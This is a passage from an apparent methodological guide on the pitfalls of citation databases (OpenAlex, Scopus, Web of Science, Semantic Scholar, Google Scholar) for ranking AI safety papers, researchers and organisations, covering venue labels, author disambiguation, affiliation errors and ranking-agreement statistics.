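OpenAlex labels each work's main source as a journal, repository, conference or other type. Haupka counted works from 2018 to 2024 under each label before and after the Walden rewrite. Conference records fell 42%, from 1,331,331 to 768,808, while works with no source type rose from 6.9 million to 11.6 million.

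Haupka doesn't trace what happened to the half a million works that lost the conference label. Many may still be in the database under a repository or no source. He counted distinct DOIs, so the figures also exclude ICML papers that have no DOI, which could have fared better or worse. Even so, a filter for conference papers returns a very different set from the one it returned in September 2025. Researchers who repeated an old OpenAlex search in 2026 could easily mistake the change in labels for a fall in conference publishing.

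OpenAlex's venue labels were already poor before Walden. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* found that many computer science venue names in a September 2024 copy of OpenAlex were missing or not properly separated from one another. It therefore took venues from DBLP and used OpenAlex only for citations, affiliations and topics.

This solved the venue problem but lost many papers. DBLP had 7,034,299 papers from 13,007 conferences and 2,031 journals, and the researchers found a unique match in OpenAlex for 3,720,575 of them, or 53%. Some of the rest may still be in OpenAlex, because the researchers left out papers with more than one possible match, and the same-year rule could reject papers that OpenAlex dates by their preprints. DBLP also abbreviates many venue names, so two of the researchers had to link conferences and journals by hand to a published venue ranking.

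### Which years Scopus and Web of Science index

A paper's venue is usually clear in a curated index, because the index includes the proceedings as a whole. It is harder to find out which years the index includes. The ICLR and PMLR proceedings pages don't list them, and evidence from other sources is incomplete.

Scopus has a source number for the NeurIPS proceedings, listed as 23669 in TU Dresden's catalogue entry for *Advances in neural information processing systems*, so it treats the proceedings as a series. The years in that entry, 1988 to 2015, describe the university's catalogue, not Scopus's coverage. ICLR has no ISSN but could still qualify for Scopus, because an archived 2018 Scopus page presents serials with an ISSN as only one of the kinds of publication it accepts.

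Web of Science includes at least some papers from NeurIPS 2017 and 2020, since Donner's data have tens of thousands of regular citations to "Attention Is All You Need" and thousands to the GPT-3 paper. These counts do not prove that Web of Science indexed the rest of those volumes. Coverage may also depend on the user's subscription. *What evidence exists on how changes in marine ecosystem structure and functioning* reports access to the conference index from 1998 onwards, which would leave out the first decade of NeurIPS.

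A database that covers a conference today may not cover its earlier years. According to *To Be or Not To Be Cited in Computer Science*, a 2012 article, Scopus has included many conferences since 2004 and Web of Science since September 2008, with some older proceedings added later. But *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) reports that neither database normally adds earlier years retroactively. In that study of highly cited documents from 2006, Web of Science lacked 11.6% of the engineering and computer science documents, and Scopus lacked 2.5%. Across all fields, about half of the documents missing from each database were missing because it began covering the journal or conference only after 2006.

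*The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system* (2019) notes that each of the two databases indexes many proceedings that the other lacks. Some proceedings may be in neither, so searching both can still miss papers. For *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher et al. (2023) searched Scopus and two publishers' libraries for machine learning papers, then searched the NeurIPS and PMLR websites separately. The extra searches significantly improved their coverage, partly by finding papers that the databases didn't index.

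The only dependable way for a subscriber to establish which years a database covers is to search for one conference and year at a time, under every version of the conference's name, and compare the number of papers with the official list. For the three main conferences from 2016 onwards, that means about 30 searches in each database. Comparing a sample of titles is also useful, since the NeurIPS figures from Semantic Scholar show that the total can be correct even when the wrong papers are listed.

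Even when a database includes a conference's complete proceedings, its citation counts can be incomplete. For *To Be or Not To Be Cited in Computer Science*, two researchers at Ghent University used software to collect the citations to 1,778 papers by 14 journal editors in 2011. Web of Science had both the citing and the cited paper in 18,342 cases, but it had recorded only 9,669 of these citations. A manual check of 210 apparently missing citations found that 19 were false alarms. After a correction for such errors, more than 40% of the 18,342 citations were missing. Conference papers lost more citations than journal articles. In the corrected counts, one editor rose from next-to-last place to third.

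These losses are far higher than the 0.9% that van Eck and Waltman later found in Web of Science, but their test excluded references without a volume and first page, which many references to conference papers lack. The 2011 figures are too old to apply to current safety papers, but they are still a reason to check a few well-known conference papers by hand before relying on either index.

### Starting from the official list

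Researchers can avoid all of these problems by taking the list of papers from the conference itself and using a citation database only to look up the citations to each paper. Incorrect venue labels in the database then do not matter, because the venue comes from the organisation that accepted the paper.

NeurIPS papers are listed on the conference's proceedings website, and ICML papers are listed on PMLR. ICLR papers from 2013 to 2025 are on OpenReview, where the researcher has to check the decision on each submission. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) collected ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 this way and found that the name of the decision field varied from year to year. It kept every submission without a "reject" decision. Requiring an explicit acceptance is safer, because a withdrawn paper may have no rejection on its page.

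DBLP is a convenient alternative because it provides each volume as a structured file. It also separates tracks that other databases mix together. For example, it lists the conference and workshop proceedings of ICLR 2013 and 2014 as different volumes. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, took all 1,066 of the conference's papers from DBLP, their citation counts from Google Scholar through a commercial search service, and their arXiv links from Semantic Scholar.

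DBLP's small team describes the database as "still pretty incomplete" and gives priority to the venues of most interest to computer scientists, so DBLP is more likely to cover large conferences than a new safety workshop. DBLP may also omit a workshop because it has no reliable source of data for it, in which case the list of papers has to come from the workshop's own page.

Official lists also contain errors. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) collected the ICML 2017 list from the web and obtained 981 entries but only 434 different titles. This may be because conference websites often list a talk and a poster for the same paper. Removing repeated titles within each year fixes most of this duplication.

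Jurgens provides a good model for a study that covers many venues. He combined records from the ACL Anthology (an archive of NLP papers), Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, OpenReview, PMLR and DBLP. He then merged duplicates by matching title, venue and year, along with identifiers such as DOIs, which left 141,710 papers from 23 venues. Combining sources finds papers that any one of them lacks, but it can also bring in their mistakes. If one source files a workshop paper under the main conference, the paper enters the list unless someone checks it against the official proceedings.

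The researcher then looks up each paper in the citation database. In Semantic Scholar, the most reliable key is the arXiv number, which roughly 80% of the papers have. A title search can find most of the others. The researcher should accept a record even if the database lists its venue as arXiv or its year is off by one. Each paper keeps its label from the official list, and only the citation count comes from the database. A TMLR paper also presented at ICLR can keep the journal as its venue, with a note of the presentation, so that it doesn't appear twice.

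Finally, researchers should report how many papers they failed to find for each conference and year. An overall match rate of 99% could hide a much lower rate for the latest conference, which has many of the newest safety papers.

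## Assigning papers to authors and organisations

Ranking safety researchers or organisations also requires working out who wrote each paper and where they worked. A conference's official list gives only authors' names, and "J. Chen" could be dozens of people. Author disambiguation means deciding which papers with similar author names are by the same person. It produces an author profile with an identifier, a list of papers and often an h-index, which is the largest number h for which the author has h papers with at least h citations each.

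### How software tells authors apart

Semantic Scholar's method is the easiest to follow because its developers published the code and the test data. *S2AND* (Subramanian, King and colleagues, 2021) describes three steps.

The software first sorts author names into blocks by surname and first initial, so "Jing Chen" and "J. Chen" go into the same block. This avoids comparing every name with every other. But if an author changes surname, their papers under the two names go into different blocks, and the later steps can't group them together.

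Next, the software estimates the probability, for each pair of papers in a block, that the same person wrote both. It compares first names, affiliations, email addresses, co-authors, venues, years and references. It also compares topics, using a neural network that gives similar scores to papers with related titles and abstracts. The software treats a shared name as stronger evidence if the name is rare.

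The last step is clustering. Each paper starts in its own cluster, and the software repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. The distance between clusters A and B is an average over all pairs of papers with one from each:

D(A, B) = average of (1 − pᵢⱼ), for every paper i in A and every paper j in B

Here pᵢⱼ is the estimated probability that papers i and j have the same author. The joining stops when the closest two clusters are further apart than a set threshold.

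Suppose a cluster holds two papers that a researcher wrote at a university. She then joins an AI company and writes a third paper on a new topic. If the software estimates a 70% probability that the third paper shares an author with one of the earlier papers and a 30% probability for the other, its distance from the cluster is (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would put all three papers in one profile, while a threshold of 0.4 would cause a false split. But raising the threshold also makes the software join more papers by different people with the same name.

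Subramanian and colleagues scored each cluster on how much of it belonged to the right person and how much of that person's work it contained. S2AND averaged 90% on B³ F1, a measure that combines the two, across seven collections of papers it had not trained on. The hand-written rules Semantic Scholar used at the time averaged 78.4%.

The improvement varied a lot between collections. On a collection of mostly Chinese names, the score rose from 53% to only 71%. On a collection of computer science papers with less ambiguous names, the old rules already scored 93%, and S2AND scored 94%.

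The researchers also removed one kind of information at a time. The score fell by 2.1 percentage points without the topic comparison, 2.0 without affiliations, 1.9 without name frequency, 1.7 without co-authors and 0.5 without references. The losses are probably small because the kinds of information overlap.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The team adapted S2AND for the live website, adding rules such as one that keeps a John's papers separate from a James's. In October 2025, Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025) mentioned an "improved version" of Semantic Scholar's algorithm in *Making AI citations count with Asta*. They planned to use it for Asta, the Allen Institute's AI research assistant, whose citation data then listed authors only as plain names. They gave no scores for the improved version, so the accuracy of Semantic Scholar's current profiles is unclear.

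### How the other databases build profiles

According to its *Disambiguation*, OpenAlex gets its author data from Crossref, PubMed, publishers' websites, the old Microsoft database and ORCID, a registry where researchers create a permanent identifier for themselves and list their works.

OpenAlex has rebuilt its system for assigning papers to authors more than once. In July 2023 it replaced all 127 million of its author identifiers (Portenoy 2023, *New OpenAlex Authors Rollout*). It later used ORCID records to match many more papers to authors, which caused new errors. The ORCID records contained more mistakes than OpenAlex had hoped (Priem 2024, *recent bugs in name disambiguation*). They also show that a person wrote a paper, but not which name on it is theirs.

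In January 2026, OpenAlex (2026) promised to completely rewrite its author-matching software by the end of March. It missed that date, but at its next quarterly meeting it reported splitting about 3.2 million profiles that had wrongly combined several people. It had not yet rejoined profiles that wrongly divided one person's work. OpenAlex estimated that ORCID data are right about 95% of the time, and said its older software had spread the errors by treating all ORCID data as correct.

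Scopus and Web of Science also build profiles with software and let authors request corrections. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (Porter, 2026) describes their profiles as more editorially curated than OpenAlex's, but they have the same kinds of error. *LEAD* (2025), a system for matching Italian academics to Scopus profiles, had to handle people with several profiles and people with the same name in similar fields. Its test set has 606 hand-checked matches, but the researchers deliberately included hard cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often Scopus is wrong.

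Harzing's *The myth of the academic superstar* (2026) reports that a lack of name disambiguation seriously distorts the list of the most-cited 1% of academics in Clarivate's Essential Science Indicators.

A safety researcher can have a low h-index in Scopus even if their profile has no errors, because Scopus leaves preprints out of every metric. Someone with ten influential arXiv preprints and two journal papers can have an h-index of at most 2.

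Google Scholar relies most on authors. Researchers have to create their own profiles, and Google's software can then add papers automatically. Researchers are responsible for removing any that aren't theirs, so there is little protection against errors that make their record look better.

### What a split or merge does to the h-index

The table shows an invented safety researcher called Lee, who has eight papers, and a second researcher with the same name, who has six.

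| Profile | Citations to each paper | h-index |
|---|---|---:|
| Lee, correct profile | 90, 40, 25, 12, 9, 7, 6, 3 | 6 |
| Lee after a false split, first half | 90, 12, 7, 3 | 3 |
| Lee after a false split, second half | 40, 25, 9, 6 | 4 |
| The other Lee, correct profile | 30, 20, 15, 11, 8, 2 | 5 |
| False merge of the two Lees | 90, 40, 30, 25, 20, 15, 12, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 3, 2 | 9 |

After a database wrongly splits Lee's papers between two profiles, a ranking lists Lee twice, with h-indexes of 3 and 4. Adding the two gives 7, which is also wrong. The only remedy is to pool the papers and recalculate the h-index.

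The false merge combines two researchers into one profile with an h-index of 9, higher than either researcher's own. Adding papers to a profile never lowers its h-index, so falsely merged profiles tend to rank near the top, and the top names need the closest checking. Duplicate paper records can also change an h-index, even if the profile contains the right works.

### Documented errors in author profiles

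Borrego and Urbano found a false split in one of OpenAlex's own example searches. In November 2025 its homepage suggested searching for Claudia Goldin, who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in economics, and the search returned three profiles with her papers scattered across them. OpenAlex has a form for requesting corrections, but Borrego and Urbano found that many requests stayed open for months. One from 27 August 2025 was still unresolved on 30 November.

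An OpenAlex profile for "Xiaohong Chen" probably makes the opposite error, combining different people into one author. Li and colleagues found that it had 19,030 publications, an h-index of 254, and a mixture of names and institutions. One person could not plausibly have written that many papers.

The problem persisted in May 2026. In *Significant errors in author information*, a forum thread started by Augustyn (2026), Jay Pfaffman reported that the profile of Daniel Schwartz, dean of Stanford's Graduate School of Education, also contained papers by a medical researcher of the same name. The profile's ORCID identifier wasn't the dean's. Pfaffman added that the profile had improved, since it once included a co-author with a completely different name.

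Porter's October 2026 study is the best evidence of how common these errors are. He compared OpenAlex and a rival database, Dimensions, with 30 institutions' publication records, which researchers or their colleagues had confirmed. OpenAlex had more than one identifier for 35.1% of the researchers he matched, against 19.6% in Dimensions.

Porter looked for merges, where one profile combines several people, among researchers whose ORCID record and Dimensions profile listed exactly the same papers. OpenAlex listed more papers for 39.2% of them and fewer for 23.3%. Random errors would produce too many papers about as often as too few, whereas merges can only add papers, so the imbalance suggests that merges are common.

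Porter works for Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions. The institutions' records may also favour Dimensions, because their software can find papers through Dimensions author identifiers and its documentation doesn't list OpenAlex as a source. These are good reasons to distrust the exact gap between the two databases, but the finding that OpenAlex splits many authors is more credible because it fits the other reports.

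The figures may not apply to safety research, because Porter counted only journal articles with Crossref DOIs. That leaves out arXiv preprints and ICML papers.

He took papers that Dimensions had added to reliable profiles in the year to September 2026, and found that OpenAlex credited only 79% of them to the same researcher's established profiles. About two-thirds of the rest were under author identifiers that OpenAlex had created since November 2025. A study that follows a fixed list of OpenAlex author identifiers saved in 2025 could therefore miss a lot of new work.

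Google Scholar's errors are easier to see because it publishes leaderboards by subject. According to Times Higher Education's *Google Scholar’s citation errors skew h-index leaderboards* (2025), Selahattin Turan topped the table for educational leadership because of more than 80,000 citations to a research guide he had only translated into Turkish. Turan said he had been unaware of the error, and he corrected his profile. A British education professor ranked highly in the same subject mainly because of papers on nuclear physics.

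In 2014 Anurag Acharya, who designed Google Scholar, argued that researchers would have an incentive to correct their profiles because anyone could check them. Reese Richardson, who studies research malpractice, told Times Higher Education that authors and institutions can also benefit from leaving mistakes uncorrected. Turan's case supports Richardson in one respect, since the error stayed public until a journalist asked about it.

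### Why safety researchers are harder to identify

Many safety researchers have published few papers, so the software that matches papers to authors has little to compare. Subramanian and colleagues found that newer papers were harder to match to the right author, largely because the most recent papers in one difficult collection were more often by junior researchers with few publications.

Papers are also harder to link to one author when that author changes employers, because the listed affiliation changes. Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain when he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", then at OpenAI, and now leads Anthropic. Software can still link his papers through his unusual name and his co-authors, but a newcomer with a common name, such as Wei Zhang, would be much harder to follow through the same moves.

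Independent researchers often give a personal email address and no institution. The missing institution probably matters more for author matching than the personal address, because removing email addresses lowered S2AND's score by only 0.4 points. Some forum authors use pseudonyms, so name-matching software cannot connect their posts with papers under their real names.

Common Chinese names make it particularly hard to assign machine learning papers to the right authors, partly because different names can become identical when written in the Latin alphabet. The resulting errors could systematically raise some Chinese researchers in a ranking and lower others.

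### Matching papers to organisations

OpenAlex assigns a paper to an organisation by comparing the affiliation text on the paper with the Research Organization Registry (ROR), which is free and gives each organisation a permanent identifier. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* (2026) counted almost 200,000 different versions of this text for the University of British Columbia.

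OpenAlex reports that, for most academic institutions, more than 98% of the links it makes to papers are correct and that it finds more than 90% of the links it should. It does worse with companies and small institutes, because it has few of their papers to learn from and their names are often short and made of common words. For example, it wrongly assigned papers from the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona to a company called Optical Sciences. Many safety organisations are small and have names like "Redwood Research" or "Conjecture", so they face the same risk.

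Jeppsson (2026), in *Example of affiliation anomaly (Oldham council)*, found that OpenAlex had also assigned authors to Oldham Council, a local authority in northern England, when their affiliation read "Independent - affiliation not provided to SSRN". It did the same with some people who described themselves as independent consultants or researchers. In the copy of OpenAlex that Jeppsson used, about 400,000 links between authors and papers named the council. A study of where safety research comes from could count such researchers as council employees.

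Records often have no affiliation. Borrego and Urbano cite a 2024 study in which more than 60% of OpenAlex records lacked some or all of their institutional information.

In 2024, Frédérique Bordignon at École des Ponts, a French engineering school, tested how well OpenAlex identified the school's publications. A search for the school found 93% of its publications listed in Web of Science, Scopus or the French archive HAL, but 24% of the records returned belonged to other institutions. With the same error rates, a search for a safety organisation with 100 papers would find 93 of them and add about 29 that weren't its own.

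Corrections fell behind in late 2025. Users could report wrong affiliations through a tool run by the French research ministry. By the end of August 2025 they had submitted 73,995 reports, of which 49,903 were closed. Three months later the totals were 106,087 and 51,420, so the number of open reports had more than doubled, from 24,092 to 54,667.

OpenAlex has since processed the reports and closed that route. It now lets only paying members correct their own affiliation links, because it says training and supervising everyone who wanted to make corrections would cost too much. Changes take about a day. The bibliometrics researcher Ivan Sterligov has objected that a university's paper count now depends partly on whether it pays. A small safety nonprofit would probably have to email OpenAlex's support team to get its links corrected.

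### The 2026 comparison with Scopus

Lovakov and Sterligov (2026) tested these links in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*. They counted papers by 200 German institutions in 630 leading journals from 2020 to 2025. They chose journals for which OpenAlex and Scopus had almost the same number of papers, so that most of the remaining difference would come from affiliations.

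OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus. Institutions ranked in nearly the same order in both databases, with a rank correlation of 0.993. This is encouraging for rankings of large universities, but much less so for safety organisations with only a few dozen papers, whose order can change if a handful of links are missing.

The choice of journals also left out some of the most relevant research. OpenAlex had only 91 papers from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* for those years, while Scopus had 2,022, so the journal didn't qualify.

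Lovakov and Sterligov then examined 67 combinations of institution and journal with large discrepancies. In 34% of the 4,645 cases where only Scopus credited the institution, OpenAlex had a likely match for the author but not the affiliation. In another 23%, it had no affiliation text for any author of the paper. They also checked published articles and found mistakes in Scopus, including authors assigned to a German physics laboratory that their articles didn't mention.

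OpenAlex updated its matching software in August and September 2026, which greatly improved its figures for recent years. Lovakov and Sterligov recommend redoing analyses that used older copies of the database. OpenAlex derives a paper's country from its institutions, so errors in the older copies may affect country shares in studies of AI safety.

### Papers with more than 100 authors

After the Walden rewrite, OpenAlex appeared to lose authors from papers with very long author lists. In *Walden authorships*, Summers (2025) reported that one paper's list had shrunk from 601 names to 100.

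Some of the missing names were still in the database. In *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, a thread begun by Fattori (2026), Ivo Bleylevens found that search results showed only 100 of a paper's 183 authors, while its individual record listed them all. But searches by institution covered only the first 100 authors. The 114th was the only one from his institution, so a search for that institution didn't return the paper.

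Fattori pointed out that this could bias comparisons, since authors from some institutions may tend to appear later in the list. Alphabetical order makes the bias worse for people whose names come late in the alphabet. Some AI papers use this order too. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021), a Stanford report, has more than 100 authors, listed mostly alphabetically, and its senior author, Percy Liang, comes last.

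OpenAlex fixed the search problem later in 2026. Lovakov and Sterligov confirmed that institution searches now cover all the authors OpenAlex holds, but search results still show only each paper's first 100 authors. Anyone who downloads these results therefore has to fetch the full record of any paper listed with 100 authors. Institution counts made between November 2025 and the fix may be too low.

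### Affiliations for all of arXiv

Afif (2017) noted in *How to get affiliations for \*all\* authors?* that arXiv's own records often lack affiliations because authors don't have to supply them. The affiliations are usually in the PDF, and COMET (2026) used a small language model to extract them from about 2.8 million papers, nearly all of arXiv up to December 2025.

The dataset has 12.1 million pairs of authors and affiliations, and COMET matched 75.8% of them to a ROR identifier. It used ROR's "single search" method, which OpenAlex also adopted. ROR's *Default affiliation matching strategy is now single search* (2026) describes this method as more accurate than ROR's previous one.

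The other 24.2%, or about 2.9 million pairs, have no identifier, but they may be just as useful for safety research because COMET keeps their affiliation text. A researcher can search that text for "Redwood Research" or "Alignment Research Center". The dataset's arXiv numbers and DOIs then make it easy to add the missing affiliations to records from OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar.

COMET can't recover affiliations that are missing from a paper, or cover reports that exist only on the web. It also excluded about 10,000 works that were too long for its model, which may include long surveys of AI safety. It lists authors only by name, so its data can help with author disambiguation but doesn't identify individual authors.

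Some small organisations have no ROR identifier, and there seems to be no published count of safety nonprofits that have one. Finding out requires looking up each organisation in the registry, including under any former names. Requesting a record is free. Until an organisation has a record, software can only leave its papers unmatched or assign them to another organisation, and a wrong assignment is harder to notice than a missing one.

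### Checking authors and organisations

For a ranking of a few dozen safety researchers, checking every profile by hand is realistic:

1. Search for every form of the author's name, and look up their best-known papers to see which profiles include them.
2. Compare those profiles with the author's record on ORCID's own website.
3. Compare them with the publication list on the author's personal page, which may include preprints and web reports that ORCID lacks.
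4. Look for papers in unrelated fields or from before the author's career began, and for an implausible number of institutions.
5. Pool the papers that pass these checks, merge their versions, and calculate the h-index from that list.

An ORCID record is useful evidence but can be incomplete, and many authors don't have one. In the transport research covered by *Beyond coauthorship*, OpenAlex had an ORCID identifier for only 55.7% of author–paper pairs. The study also found 164 suspected cases in which OpenAlex had created an extra profile for an established researcher with the wrong ORCID identifier. Personal pages can be out of date or list only selected work.

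Porter excluded OpenAlex profiles with more than 40 institutions and used a limit of 20 as a stricter test. These limits are reasonable for deciding which profiles to check first, but a long list of institutions doesn't prove that a profile combines several people. For example, Borrego and Urbano found eight and eleven incorrect past institutions on their own profiles.

A study of thousands of authors can check only a sample of their profiles. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which followed researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, checked 100 random authors in OpenAlex. For 96 of them, every paper in the profile was certainly theirs. With a sample of that size, the true share could be between about 90% and 98%. The check was designed to find papers by other people, so it could have missed cases where one author's papers were split across several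 profiles. Chinese researchers were also less common at these conferences then, so the result may overstate accuracy for today's authors.

Analysts should therefore check the profiles of a sample of safety researchers for both errors, counting the papers that belong to someone else and the author's own papers that are missing. The sample should include extra newcomers and people with common names, and analysts should report the error rates for these groups separately. They should also check all of the top 20 or so authors in the ranking by hand, including any outside the sample.

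To check which papers belong to an organisation, a researcher can compare the database's results with the publication list on the organisation's website, then search the original affiliation text for the organisation's full name, abbreviation and former names. Staff lists are a poor substitute, because someone who now works at Anthropic may have written their best-known safety paper elsewhere.

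## Testing whether a ranking of safety work holds

Even after merging the versions of each paper and checking its venue and authors, two researchers can make equally reasonable choices and rank the same safety papers differently. For example, counting preprint citations puts RoBERTa ahead of GPT-3 in Web of Science. Faulty data can also change a ranking, as when a bad record left "Attention Is All You Need" with a small fraction of its citations in OpenAlex. To test a ranking, a researcher writes down the conclusion, such as "these ten works are the most cited", then changes one choice at a time and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

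### A test set of safety works

A sensible first test uses a few works that together cover every form of publication, because the databases differ most in how they treat those forms. Each count needs a date and a source. For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus on 20 June 2025 for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. The three numbers in this table come from their list of the 20 most cited results.

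| Work | Form | Google Scholar | Semantic Scholar | OpenAlex | Scopus | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) | Preprint only | | | | Absent | Absent |
| "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) | Preprint and conference | | | | | |
| "Ignore Previous Prompt" (2022) | Preprint and workshop | | | | Absent | Absent |
| "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) | Web article | | | | Absent | Absent |
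| "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) | Web report | | | | Absent | Absent |
| "Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits" (2021) | Journal | | | | 104 | |
| "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) | Conference | | | | 80 | |
| *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015) | Book | | | | 60 | |

A blank cell still needs a dated count. "Absent" means the database's rules exclude the work or give it no citation count. A search should confirm this, because Web of Science unexpectedly has a record for RoBERTa.

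Three counts from one database are too few to test a ranking, so the examples below use invented numbers where marked. Someone with subscriptions to both databases could fill in the table in an afternoon. All the counts should be taken on or near the same day.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of works at a time. A pair agrees if both databases put the same work ahead, and disagrees if they put different works ahead:

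τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose one database ranks four works A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the same order in both rankings and one, B and C, is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Swapping two neighbouring works lowers tau less in a longer list. Twenty works make 190 pairs, so one such swap gives a tau of (189 − 1)/190 = 0.99, whether the works are in first and second place or in 19th and 20th. A high tau for a long list is therefore weak evidence about which work comes first.

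The overlap of the top ten is more useful for a claim about the most influential works. It is the number of works that appear in both databases' top tens, divided by ten. If seven works appear in both lists, the overlap is 70%.

The length of the full list affects this measure too. Two top tens drawn at random from 100 works would share one work on average, so an overlap of 70% is far above chance. But two top tens from a list of 12 works must share at least eight. Overlap also ignores the order within the top ten, and a few citations can change the overlap when tenth and eleventh place are close. Researchers should therefore report it with tau and the citation counts on either side of the cut-off.

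### Absent works and zero counts

Before calculating tau, the researcher has to decide what to do with works that one database lacks. This invented example has eight safety works:

| Work | Form | Harvested index | Curated index |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Preprint only | 5,000 | Absent |
| B | Conference | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| C | Journal | 1,200 | 700 |
| D | Web article | 900 | Absent |
| E | Conference | 800 | 260 |
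| F | Journal | 600 | 310 |
| G | Workshop | 400 | Absent |
| H | Book | 150 | 60 |

If the researcher leaves out absent works, five works and ten pairs remain. Only E and F change places, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. If the researcher enters zeros for them instead, there are 28 pairs. Of these, 15 agree, 10 disagree and three are ties between absent works, so τ = (15 − 10)/28 = 0.18. Statistical software often calculates tau-b, which adjusts for ties and gives 0.19 here.

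The zeros are wrong because the curated index never counted citations to A, D and G. But 0.80 is misleading on its own because it excludes the most cited work in the harvested index. The researcher should report 0.80 as the agreement on five of the eight works and name the other three. A cited reference search in the curated index could also recover counts for some of them.

One missing citation count can change how organisations rank. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared citations to generative AI papers by five companies and six universities. It used OpenAlex, found no Anthropic papers there, and added papers from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. The dataset includes an early version of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, without a citation count. The later version, by Long Ouyang and colleagues, had 13,000 citations.

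Those 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to 30,709, putting it ahead of Stanford's 19,701. The study doesn't name the database they came from, and OpenAlex may have had fewer, but even a sixth of them would put OpenAI ahead. In one of its statistical tests, the study also replaced missing values with zeros.

### Estimating the citations that both databases miss

Two databases can agree closely and still be missing many citations. The overlap between their lists of citing papers gives a rough estimate of how many citations both miss. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark one catch, release it and see what share of a second catch is marked.

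Suppose database 1 lists 400 papers that cite a safety report, database 2 lists 300, and 240 are on both lists. Database 1 therefore found 240 of database 2's 300 papers, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the citing papers, its 400 papers imply a total of 500:

estimated total = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

The two lists contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different papers, so the estimate is that both databases missed another 40.

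The estimate is reliable only if being in one database makes a paper no more likely to be in the other. Citation databases don't meet this condition because they share sources such as arXiv and Crossref. A citing paper in those sources is likely to be in both databases, while a forum post is likely to be in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

In the example, the real total might be 800, made up of 500 papers that the databases can find through their sources and 300 forum posts and web reports that they can't. The formula would still give 500, because it estimates only the papers that the databases can find. The two databases would have missed 340 documents rather than 40.

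Matching errors have the opposite effect. If the researcher recognised only 200 of the 240 shared papers, the estimate would rise to 600. The researcher therefore needs to merge the lists carefully first, and two databases that share few sources are a better pair than OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

The two lists can also show why a database lacks a citation. Rodrigues, Lopes and Batista (2025), in *Detecting incoherent citation data among three bibliometric platforms*, wrote software that compares the citing documents in OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science, matching them by DOI, then by title, year and type. If Scopus or Web of Science lacks a citation that another database lists, the software searches that database for the citing document to determine whether it missed the citation or doesn't include the document at all.

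They ran the software on papers from their university in Lisbon, published in 2015, 2018 and 2021. In the 1,989 papers they could compare, it found 1,075 missed citations in Web of Science and 1,137 in Scopus. Web of Science missed a larger share of the citations to newer papers, averaging 13% per paper for 2021 and 5% for 2015. Papers with few citations raise the 2021 average. Web of Science missed 9% of all citations to that year's papers.

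These figures may be too high, because the software doesn't check that the citing document really cites the paper. It could therefore count a false link in OpenAlex as a citation that Web of Science missed. The sample also excludes papers without DOIs, so it probably provides little evidence about many conference papers on safety.

Even small losses can reorder papers with similar counts. Scopus missed an average of 6.5% of the citations to each 2021 paper. In the list by Azmi and colleagues, the papers in 11th to 20th place had between 46 and 54 citations. If Scopus had missed 6.5% of the citations to one of the papers with 48, its corrected count would be about 51, which would place it above the three papers with 50.

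### The Springer Nature metadata fault

Databases can also agree because they share an error. A 2018 *Nature Communications* article on the black feathers of birds of paradise had thousands of citations in some databases and a few hundred in others. The first four figures in this table come from Kriváchy (2025), *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals*, and the others from Retraction Watch's *Bug in Springer Nature metadata may be causing ‘significant, systemic’ citation inflation*.

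| Source | Citations | Date |
|---|---:|---|
| The journal's website | Over 7,400 | October 2025 |
| OpenCitations | 7,181 | October 2025 |
| Crossref | 6,476 | October 2025 |
| Semantic Scholar | 5,279 | October 2025 |
| Scopus | 1,323 | November 2025 |
| Google Scholar | 584 | November 2025 |
| Web of Science | 582 | November 2025 |

The journal is online-only and identifies articles by number, not page. The feather paper was article 1 of its volume. Kriváchy found that most formats of Springer Nature's data feed left out the article number and gave every article a starting page of 1. A reference to any article in the volume could therefore list its page as "1", and matching software would count it as a citation of article 1. The fault gave a few papers thousands of extra citations and took a few each from a great many others. In both *Nature Communications* and *Scientific Reports*, five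 of the ten most cited articles were numbered 1.

Springer Nature said the conclusions could be misleading because of incomplete data. But Crossref's *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* confirmed about 150,000 wrong links to the publisher's works. About a quarter came from publishers' data and the rest from Crossref's matching software. Crossref changed the software on 29 January 2026, which protects references submitted since then. When it announced the change, it had not yet corrected the older links.

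Nees Jan van Eck, who studies citation data at Leiden University, told Chemistry World that errors in Crossref's data could spread to OpenAlex, OpenCitations and others. He found the same problem at other publishers on a much smaller scale. A researcher who compared only Crossref and OpenCitations would have found two similar counts for the feather paper, both far too high.

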